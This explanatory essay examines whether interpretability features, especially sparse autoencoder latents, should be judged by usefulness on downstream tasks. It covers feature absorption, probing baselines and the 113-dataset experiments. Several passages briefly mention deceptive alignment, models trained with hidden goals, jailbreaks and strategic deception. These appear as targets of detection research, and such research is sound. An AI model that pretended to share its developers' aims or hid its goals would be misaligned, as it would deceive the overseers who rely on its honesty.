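# Judging interpretability features by how useful they are on downstream tasks

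## What a feature is meant to be and why no definition settles it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies the computations inside a neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. Today the field mainly studies language models. Researchers often start by breaking a model's internal state into parts that a person can understand one at a time, which they call features. They don't agree on exactly what the word means. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call the notion "central yet elusive". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in a space of numbers and pieces of circuits among its meanings, and attributes the ambiguity to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

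The lack of a settled definition matters more because nobody has a list of the true features of any large language model. When a tool produces a few thousand candidate features, researchers have no such list to check them against.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically a few thousand numbers long. This list is called the activation, and later layers use it to compute their own.

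Some units in image classifiers stand for a single concept, such as those that respond to curves and little else. Such units are rare in language models, where most are polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things, as an image unit might respond to both cats and cars. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity.

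Directions seem to fit concepts better than single numbers do. An activation is an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept can correspond to a direction that involves many neurons. The classic example uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a single word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalises this by giving each feature its own direction W. When several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + ….

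Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong version is that all concepts are directions, and its weak version is that only some are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds good support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one, such as concepts that a model spreads over several interacting subspaces. The survey treats the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings.

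### More concepts than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use this to store many more features than they have dimensions, by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

The drawback is interference. When one feature is present, its neighbours look faintly present too. There is little interference if features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them apply to any given input. For example, a sentence about tennis is rarely also about baking or tax law.

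Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training small networks to represent five artificial features, of differing importance, in two dimensions. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

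Large language models probably do the same, but this is only a guess. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that these neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is the sum of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to learn the stock. That is the job of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that takes an activation x and rebuilds it in two steps. The encoder comes first:

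h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

W_E is a matrix with one row for each unit of the SAE, b_E holds one adjustable offset for each unit, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The units are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than there are numbers in x. The decoder then builds a copy:

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Each column of W_D is the direction that belongs to one latent, so the copy is a weighted sum of the directions of whichever latents are active. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers, over a great many activations, to make this loss small:

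loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by a constant λ, which penalizes using many latents. Counting the active latents would be more direct, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. People still report that count, averaged over inputs, as an SAE's sparsity, under the name L0. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a larger λ leaves fewer latents active, which makes the copy easier to read but less accurate.

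In a small example, activations have two numbers and the SAE has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and no decoder offset. The rows of W_E are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), and b_E is (0, 0, −2). For the input x = (3, 4), multiplying by the rows gives −1, −2 and 7, adding the offsets gives −1, −2 and 5, and ReLU leaves h = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs x exactly from one latent. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5.

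The values h = (3, 4, 0) would rebuild the same activation equally well from the first two directions, but they add up to 7, so the loss is 0.7 and training moves away from them. Suppose the model actually computes with the first two directions, say "red" and "round", and the third is only where red round things end up. The SAE would still learn a single "apple" latent, and we couldn't detect the error from the loss.

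In the same example, a value of 4.95 for the third latent gives a slightly lower loss than 5 (0.4975 against 0.5), because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. This is the "shrinkage" that several later SAE designs try to remove. If the third direction could also grow to (6, 8), a value of 0.5 would give the same result as 5 with a tenth of the penalty. SAE training usually prevents this by holding every decoder direction to length one.

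### The definitions on offer

None of this machinery comes with a definition of a feature. Several are in circulation, and each gets at least one case wrong.

The broadest definition of a feature is any property, or function, of the input. Elhage and colleagues object that this is too inclusive. "Cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two features, but all three are equally functions of the input.

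One could narrow this to properties that people understand. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) does so, with the example of a model that reads "dog" and encodes "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". But this definition excludes properties that a model uses and people don't understand. If AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, relies on some chemical structure that no chemist has described, that structure is surely a feature of AlphaFold. Bereska and Gavves add adversarial examples, images with changes too small to see that still fool a classifier. One reading is that the classifier relies on real patterns that mean nothing to humans.

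Bereska and Gavves define features without reference to humans, as the units of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. But it is unclear when the splitting stops. In one experiment, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder of a first, and a latent for "Einstein" split into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Perhaps "Einstein" was never a feature, or perhaps the model does use it as a unit and decomposition, taken far enough, will split anything.

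A feature could also be defined as a direction that the model computes with. Barez and colleagues offer a careful version of this definition, in which a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. They caution that this may not identify a unique feature for refusal. Researchers have found a single direction that pushes a chat model towards or away from refusing requests, which meets the definition, but other structures in other layers may meet it too, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. One condition can also hold without the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that latents with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on the output, and that even a latent which is both readable and causally relevant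 need not give a stable direction for changing the output.

Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. This rules out arbitrary combinations such as "cat plus car" and allows for features people don't yet understand, such as unknown chemistry. They concede that the definition is slightly circular. It also makes the features of today's model depend on a bigger model that nobody has trained. A small model might rely on a crude shortcut that any larger model would outgrow. The definition wouldn't count that shortcut as a feature, even though someone debugging the small model would need to find it.

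Finally, some researchers simply call whatever the SAE finds a feature. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown patterns, defines a feature in an SAE as the activation that a single latent computes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word similarly, which leaves how such units relate to human concepts as a separate question. The question arises because one latent can cover several meanings. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained an SAE with about 4,000 latents on a model that turns texts into vectors. One of its latents responds to mathematical transforms, to electrical transformers and to the question of whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. In an SAE 32 times larger, separate latents cover these meanings.

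A second problem with the habit is that what counts as a feature depends on the SAE's random start and size. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the same SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the latents recur. Peng and colleagues, however, found that about 70% of the directions in their 4,000-latent SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE they trained. Whether the other 30% count as features would depend on the size of the SAE.

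It is safer to use two terms. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" for the unit in the SAE and "feature" for the concept in the model, which a latent may or may not capture.

### Why a low training loss is not enough

There is a tempting way out of all this. The SAE's loss is precise, so let the features be whatever minimises it.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, describes a limiting case in which sparsity and accurate reconstruction don't produce an explanation. An SAE of unlimited width that may use only one latent at a time could give every distinct activation its own latent, pointing in that activation's direction. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing about how the activations relate to each other or what they have in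 common.

Among all SAEs that reconstruct activations perfectly, the lookup table has the lowest possible penalty. When all directions have length one, the latents' values must add up to at least the length of the activation they rebuild, because a straight line is the shortest path. For x = (3, 4) that minimum is 5, and a single latent pointing directly at x reaches it. Real SAEs don't become lookup tables because they have a limited number of latents, but nobody has a principled way to choose that number. Removing the penalty doesn't help, since Shu and colleagues note that an SAE without it could simply memorise its training data.

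A more refined hope is that, under the right conditions, only one dictionary will do. Peng and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. They assume that each activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions out of a true set of M, that the directions don't crowd together, and that the features turn up in every combination with enough variety. Then no other dictionary of size M can describe every activation exactly with K or fewer active directions. Any smaller dictionary must, for some input, use at least twice as many. (The lookup table escapes the theorem because its size has no limit.)

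They illustrate this intuition with an invented word. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin "sidewalktree" to name both in one word, but would then need two words, "nosidewalk sidewalktree", to mention a tree on its own.

The theorem assumes that true features exist rather than proving it, and Peng and colleagues note that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumptions. Barez and colleagues are less hopeful about real models. Such guarantees need directions that overlap little, and they think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. They recommend treating an SAE's output as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

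### Feature absorption

The assumption about combinations fails in a common case, when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a model that represents both facts never has the first without the second. Peng and colleagues show that the directions in such a hierarchy are not unique. Subtracting some of the parent's direction (starting with S) from the child's (being the word "short"), and raising the parent's strength to compensate, leaves the activation unchanged.

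A version of this happens in SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues named it feature absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, each present with strength 1. In the readable solution, each has its own latent, and both latents are active on the word "short", with values that add up to 2. In the alternative, the "short" latent's direction already includes "starts with S", and the "starts with S" latent is inactive on this word. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the values now add up to 1. (If the combined direction must have length one, the total is about 1.41, which is still less than 2.) Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as the "short" latent's direction includes more of the "starts with S" direction. As the SAE improves on its training objective in this way, its "starts with S" latent becomes a less accurate indicator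 of whether a word starts with S.

They first confirmed this with four artificial features whose true directions they knew. The SAE recovered all four when the features occurred independently. They then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, changing nothing else, and the latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present.

To look for the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they also used linear probes and ablation. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples to detect whether a given concept is present. Ablation means setting a latent or a direction to zero and seeing what changes downstream. In one SAE they found a latent that tracked "starts with S" well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect). It did not activate on the token "short",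 although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Ablating that latent had by far the largest effect on whether the model gave S as the first letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, so this latent was carrying the missing "starts with S" information.

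Someone who looked only at the examples where the first latent is active would think it cleanly detected words that start with S. Karvonen and colleagues call such latents "gerrymandered". One might activate on 95% of the words that start with S, for example, and skip an arbitrary 5%. Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of language-model SAEs and found absorption in all of them, with more in the wider and sparser ones. They concluded that tuning width or sparsity would not solve the problem.

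That conclusion now looks a little too pessimistic. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents and followed the latent for the prefix "a". In the smallest SAE, it activated on 96% of the inputs that start with "ab". With 2,048 latents, it activated on only 24%, because a separate "ab" latent covered the others. Recovery of the parent feature, "a", rose again at much larger sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, so much of it may come from a sparsity setting that is too strict. The two teams agree about sparsity but differ about width. They studied different kinds of model with different measures, and Peng and colleagues present their explanation as a sketch for others to test.

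The loss was low and the reconstruction was good, so neither revealed the fault. The researchers could call the S-latent wrong only because they already knew which words start with S and had a probe to check it against. Nobody has such a list for most of what a language model represents.

### Steering, unlearning and baselines

Latents are also supposed to be useful. Usefulness can be measured without a list of true features, which is why it has been proposed as a way to judge features. One use is detecting a concept. Another is steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs, for example by adding a multiple of a latent's direction. A third is unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, while leaving its other abilities intact.

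Any such score needs a baseline, a simpler or standard method applied to the same task. For detection, the obvious baseline is a linear probe on the raw activations. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues compared this probe with the best-matching latents from a large public collection of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and none of the SAEs did as well as the probe.

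## Usefulness as the test of a feature

To judge a dictionary by its usefulness is to ask what people can do with it that they couldn't do as well without it. An exact version of the question fixes a model, a downstream task (one that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability) and a set of baselines that get the same data and the same care. The usefulness of a dictionary D on a task T is then

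u(D, T) = (score of the best method that uses D) − (score of the best baseline)

Suppose the task is to flag prompts that ask for medical advice. A linear probe on the raw activations classifies 94% of prompts correctly, the best method using dictionary A classifies 91% correctly, and the best method using dictionary B classifies 88% correctly. Relative to the probe, the dictionaries' usefulness is −3 and −6 points. A is the better dictionary for this task, but someone who already has the probe has no reason to use either.

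To score a dictionary of features with a single number, researchers would have to choose a list of tasks and decide how much each one matters. Both choices depend on what the researchers want to do, so facts about the model can't settle them.

### Usefulness and three other qualities

People want other things from latents besides usefulness. A latent is interpretable if a person can describe when it is active well enough to predict its activity on new text. A dictionary has high reconstruction fidelity if it rebuilds the model's activations with little error. A latent is causally faithful if the model uses what the latent represents in its computation, so that changing the latent changes the output as one would expect from its description. Any of these properties can be present without the others, and without usefulness.

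In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe an extreme hypothetical case, a dictionary of 100,000 latents for activations of 2,000 numbers. Of these latents, 98,000 each respond to one particular pair of adjacent tokens, which makes them easy to describe, but they add nothing to the reconstruction. The reconstruction depends on every one of the other 2,000, which together carry the whole activation but individually mean nothing to a reader. This dictionary would do very well on the usual interpretability score, which is an average over all latents. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active, which would lower this dictionary's score.

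A latent can be readable and help the reconstruction without being causally faithful. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that resembles the "apple" latent. A model represents three colours and three shapes, and a large SAE learns the nine combinations, such as "blue square", instead of the six individual colours and shapes. The "blue square" latent is clear, accurate and useful for finding blue squares. But if the model computes with colour and shape separately, nobody can use this latent to remove "blue" and leave "square" alone.

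A latent can also score well on a task because of a flaw in the dataset. When Smith and colleagues looked for latents that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, one of the best seemed to be a latent for question marks. Their harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The latent therefore detected harm well on that data, but it would have done terribly on almost any other data. They noticed the problem only because the latent was interpretable. They then cleaned up the data, so a latent that was useless for their intended task still helped them debug the dataset.

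A latent that tracks whether a bracket is still open could be readable and causally faithful but still not help someone who wants to catch dangerous requests.

Much SAE research has used how well an SAE reconstructs a model's activations at a given sparsity as a proxy for its usefulness. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels report in a post about their tests of SAEs that newer designs had improved on this metric but were no better at detecting concepts in difficult conditions.

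### Three claims that share a name

"We should judge features by their usefulness" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may not support the others.

The modest version of the claim is that the more useful of two dictionaries is better. This ranking is true by definition for tasks that researchers have already scored, so the claim is substantial only if the ranking also holds for tasks they haven't scored. Results in which A beats B on one task and loses on the next, with no pattern that lets anyone predict the winner, would refute it. An overall ranking already looks doubtful, though a ranking for one kind of task is easier to defend. Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs of different sizes and found that the larger SAEs held information the smaller ones lacked, but also had more latents that combine concepts, such as "blue" and "square" in a single "blue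 square" latent. They call the choice of size subjective and advise trying several sizes for each task.

A bolder version of the claim is that usefulness is evidence that the latents match real features of the model. This is true only if a dictionary that matches the real features is more likely to succeed than one that doesn't. Researchers could refute it for a given task by showing that dictionaries known not to match succeed about as often as those that do.

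In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features, though they accounted for 71% of the variance in the data. On real activations, baselines built partly from random values nearly matched trained SAEs at interpretability, concept detection and causal editing. If a partly random dictionary can pass a test, passing it is weak evidence about the model. There may still be harder tests that only a dictionary closely matching the model would pass.

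Chance is also a problem for the evidence claim, because a dictionary contains so many latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that correlating latents with task labels suffers badly from multiple testing. If a test wrongly passes 1% of irrelevant latents, about 160 out of 16,000 would pass by chance. Retesting on fresh data will remove most of these, but it won't remove a question-mark latent if the fresh data has the same flaw.

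The most radical version of this view is that once we know what a dictionary is useful for, there is no further question about whether its latents are real features, or at least none worth asking. Refuting it would require a case where knowing whether the latents are real features predicts something that the task scores don't.

Feature absorption seems to be a case where understanding a latent helps a user in a way that its score does not. From the F1 score of the "starts with S" latent, a user can learn that it makes errors, but not where. A user who knows about the absorption can predict that the latent will miss the word "short". Someone who thinks usefulness should replace the question of what the model really represents could answer that predicting failures is just one more task, and that the explanation matters only because it helps there. This is a fair answer, but it makes the claim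 much less radical, because asking what the model really represents is then a good way to be useful.

### The DeepMind team's argument

The post by Smith and colleagues is the best-known case for testing SAEs by usefulness. Put as premises and a conclusion, their argument is:

1. Nobody has a ground truth for the features of a language model, so nobody can check an SAE against it.
2. Many important goals may need only a decent approximation to what the model computes.
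3. If SAEs will eventually help with those goals, they should let people do something new today.
4. So researchers should pick a task that makes no reference to interpretability and compare SAEs with well-built baselines on it.

The lack of a ground truth is the least controversial part of the argument. Smith and colleagues think that SAEs find far more structure than chance would produce, but they note that when you type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, the latents that activate often don't fit a crisp explanation. They doubt that current SAEs come close to finding a set of true concepts, and they aren't sure that such a set exists. More recent work hasn't changed this position much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that large dictionaries are now feasible but still don't give a reliable inventory of a trained model's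 features.

A ground truth does exist in some cases. Korznikov and colleagues built one into their data, and other researchers train a model to have a specific hidden goal and then check whether a tool finds it. These checks are worth having, though a tool that works on artificial features might still fail on natural ones. Even where we have no list of the true features, true features may still exist. The lack of a list is a reason to look for indirect evidence, but it doesn't support the replacement claim.

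The premise that an approximation is enough is more contentious. Smith and colleagues argue that goals such as debugging strange failures and detecting deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, don't necessarily require finding every true feature. Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, says that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill in the gaps.

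Whether it helps depends on which concepts are in the missing 10%. Dictionaries don't miss concepts at random. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. If specific concepts tend to go missing first, the chance of catching a rare and specific kind of deception on a given occasion would be lower than the 81% or so expected if the missing concepts were a random sample.

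Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who debated the post with its authors, thinks many people were excited about SAEs because of a plan called enumerative safety. The plan requires exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability, so a decent approximation would not have satisfied them. Marks doesn't share their hope for the plan, and doubts that exhaustive detail would be much more useful than a vague picture.

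Marks holds that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, then even vague interpretability should already be useful. This is a strong form of the premise that a technique should do something new today. An obvious objection is that young techniques often fail at first. Kantamneni and Engels, whose results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were mostly negative, concede that "many great scientific advances took years to bear fruit". They think it is reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious kind of SAE, as long as nobody takes this to mean that current SAEs are great.

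Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published later in 2025, argues that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps and that research with feedback goes faster. The team bases this partly on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and says it learned far more from work on concrete tasks. The team also wants its research to bring benefits within about ten years, so researchers with more time could reasonably be more patient. It makes an exception where today's models permit only very limited tasks, since it is then usually best to wait for more capable models.

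That exception means something that fails today could still succeed later, so the premise works better as a statement about probability. Smith and colleagues treat it this way, saying that no single negative result should change anyone's mind by much. They were worried because several groups had looked for compelling uses of SAEs and found few. If SAEs were a big step forward, such uses should have been easier to find.

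### Choosing the task and the baseline

Smith and colleagues wanted a task that they could measure objectively, that other people cared about and where SAEs could plausibly have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. They would have counted it as a success if an SAE beat the baselines, and would have been encouraged if one came close while working in a clearly different way. Linear probes did better than probes built on SAE latents.

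*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) calls for rigorous tests of interpretability methods against well-built baselines on downstream tasks. This recommendation comes from experience. Elsewhere, Kantamneni and Engels describe repeatedly being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", until they tried hard to find a strong alternative and the advantage vanished.

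Even a comparison with a strong baseline is of little use if the task is badly chosen. Marks objects that the harmful-intent experiment was a poor test of SAEs. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a classifier limited to a few of its latents might not generalise any better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is something people care about, so if probes can find it and SAEs can't, this still counts against SAEs. The two positions are compatible, because the team member defends ranking SAEs below probes on this one task, while Marks objects to using that result to judge the quality of the decomposition.

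Another complaint is that a task with labels starts from a concept someone already has. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are valuable for finding concepts nobody had thought to label, which a detection benchmark can't measure. The usefulness criterion can accommodate this objection by including other kinds of task. In an experiment that Google DeepMind gives as an example, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. This task can be stated without mentioning latents, and it rewards discovery.

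The DeepMind team suggests choosing tasks by asking whether success would change your mind about progress towards the final goal. They warn that people can overfit to any stand-in for that goal. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark made of such admissions but fail to detect strategic deception.

### If the test defines the concept

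Physicists had a similar argument a century ago. Percy Bridgman worked at pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, where every existing gauge failed, so he had to invent new measures. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he proposed that a concept is nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. On this view, length is what you get by laying a rod end to end along an object. Astronomers who measure distance with light are, strictly speaking, using a different concept and should use a different word for it.

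The replacement claim treats "feature" as a name for whatever scores well on certain tasks, so the standard objection to Bridgman applies to it. Detection, steering and unlearning are different procedures, so they would define three different concepts of a feature, and every new benchmark would add another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports the philosopher Carl Hempel's complaint that such a proliferation of concepts would be unmanageable and would defeat the aim of a simple, unified account of nature.

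Bridgman did allow one name for two procedures if their results agreed wherever both applied. For features, the results of detection and steering often disagree. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes probes that detect a concept accurately even though steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. Another participant in the debate with Marks had found the same with linear probes, whereas the difference between the average activations of the two classes worked well for both detection and steering. By Bridgman's rule, there is more reason to use the single name "feature" for that direction than for the probe's.

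Letting the test define the concept also rules out asking whether the test is a good measurement. As the philosopher Donald Gillies emphasised, a measurement that defines its own concept is automatically valid. People who build benchmarks for SAEs do ask whether their measurements are good, and they should, but the question makes sense only if "feature" means something more than whatever scores well.

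A consistent defender of the replacement claim could give up the word "feature" and talk only about tools and tasks. But then success on one task would give no reason to expect success on another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, two dictionaries could perform equally well on every task tried so far and differ on the next one.

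### What psychologists did instead

Psychologists who design tests of anxiety or intelligence also lack a ground truth. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes two ways of defending such a test. One applies when the tester cares only about predicting some outcome. For example, an employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about. A correlation with that outcome is then enough to defend the test. Someone who makes only the ranking claim is in the same position.

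Sometimes a tester claims that a test measures an underlying quality, which Cronbach and Meehl call a construct. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations, and it might measure academic ambition instead. The anxiety interpretation would be supported if high scorers seemed tense to people who know them, if patients with anxiety disorders scored higher, and if scores were unrelated to things that ambition would predict, such as career aims. Confidence comes from many successful predictions of different kinds, and from finding no correlation where the theory expects none.

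A latent that detects harmful prompts in one dataset is very weak evidence that the model has a "harmful intent" feature. The evidence would be much stronger if the latent also activated on harmful requests in other languages, if it stayed inactive on crime novels, and if ablating it changed the model's refusals. Any one of these results would add more evidence than ten more detection datasets of the same sort.

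Cronbach and Meehl also explain how a test can become more trusted than the standard that first justified it. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and fitted into a theory of heat, and now we trust them over our hands. Usefulness on today's tasks could serve, as touch did, as a rough starting point that a better account of features would later correct. But thermometer readings alone wouldn't have been enough to replace touch as the standard. That also took regular laws and, eventually, a theory of what heat is.

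Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction, and all three fit the DeepMind result. The test may not measure the construct, which here would mean that the SAE failed to capture harmful intent. The theory behind the prediction may be wrong, as Marks believes, and good features may not make sparse classifiers generalise better. Or the experiment may have been flawed. Smith and colleagues became less sure that even an ideal SAE should have outperformed the linear probes, and they had used SAE latents to clean the data, which probably helped the linear probes too.

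Cronbach and Meehl insist that anyone who revises a theory to save it must then test the revision on new data. Marks suggests a suitable experiment, in which people read the latents and judge which ones a classifier may rely on.

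## Detecting concepts with latents and with linear probes

In most tests of latents as detectors, an algorithm picks the latents, usually by k-sparse probing, without a person inspecting them. Researchers then compare the result with an ordinary linear probe trained on the same examples. So far the linear probe has usually done better.

### How k-sparse probing works

Suppose someone has a thousand prompts labelled "medical" or "not medical" and wants a detector for medical prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues would run the model on every prompt and record the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt. They would pass each activation through an SAE's encoder to get a value for every latent, and then compute for each latent i

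dᵢ = |average of hᵢ over positive examples − average of hᵢ over negative examples|

They keep the k latents with the largest dᵢ and fit a logistic regression to their values:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + … + wₖhₖ + b)))

Here h₁ to hₖ are the values of the chosen latents. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. When k is 1, the probe is a threshold on a single latent.

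Suppose an SAE has four latents whose average values are 3.0, 0.3, 1.0 and 5.0 on medical prompts and 0.1, 0, 0.4 and 4.9 on the rest. The differences dᵢ are 2.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so a probe with k = 2 keeps the first and third latents. It drops the fourth, which is the most active but is about equally active on both groups. This ranking can also drop a useful latent. If the second latent is exactly 0.3 on every medical prompt and 0 on every other prompt, it separates the two groups perfectly, but it still ranks below the third because dᵢ doesn't depend on how much a latent varies. Other rankings avoid this problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, ranks latents by how much information about the label you get from knowing whether each one is active. The choice of ranking may not matter much in practice, since Smith and colleagues tried two ways of choosing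 latents and got similar results.

A linear probe on raw activations is called dense because it uses every number in the activation. For Gemma 2 9B, the Google model used in both main experiments below, such a probe has about 3,500 weights.

Both teams score probes by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging an example.

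### Why researchers expected latents to help

A dense probe should outperform SAE latents on data like its training data. The probe can use any direction in the activation, while an SAE learns its directions without labels and loses part of the activation. Researchers hoped latents would do better than probes on data from a different source.

Smith and colleagues explain this by distinguishing three kinds of pattern a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples and disappears with enough data. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original source but not elsewhere. If most of the spam in a collection mentions prizes, mentioning a prize will predict spam among unseen messages from the same collection, but perhaps not among next year's messages. The true signal predicts the concept everywhere. A dense probe can blend thousands of faint cues of all three kinds. If latents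 match the concepts a model uses, a probe limited to a few of them should rely on the most important ones, which should carry over to new data.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, a latent for "mentions a prize" can be just as clean as a latent for "spam", so a preference for clean latents doesn't favour the true signal. Smith and colleagues raised this problem themselves after seeing their results. Second, the argument faces the multiple-testing problem described earlier, because a probe with k = 16 has only 17 adjustable numbers, but its 16 latents may be chosen from a dictionary of a million.

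### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks range from easy ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. For each dataset, they trained probes on SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, using k = 16 and k = 128. The five baselines trained on raw activations were logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

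They tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the baselines. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best AUC on held-out validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the set of methods, picked again in the same way, and recorded the new test AUC. The difference between the two test AUCs measures how much the SAE probes help. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test. It is a practical form of the usefulness formula, in which the best method is the one someone would have picked before seeing the test data. Without this rule, a researcher could try many SAE probes, report whichever did best on the test data, and mistake luck for an advantage.

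With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. That can happen when an SAE probe scores best on the validation data by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that adding several SAE probes at once makes this more likely. But when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the baseline still did better on average.

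They hadn't expected SAEs to help much under these easy conditions, so they made the task harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** they cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- **Class imbalance:** they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- **Label noise:** they flipped up to half of the training labels and tested on correct ones.
- **Shifted data:** they trained on eight datasets as usual and tested on altered versions, for example with the text in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

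When labels are noisy or the data shifts, the validation examples no longer resemble the test examples, so it makes little sense to pick a method by its validation score. The experiments in these two settings compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe.

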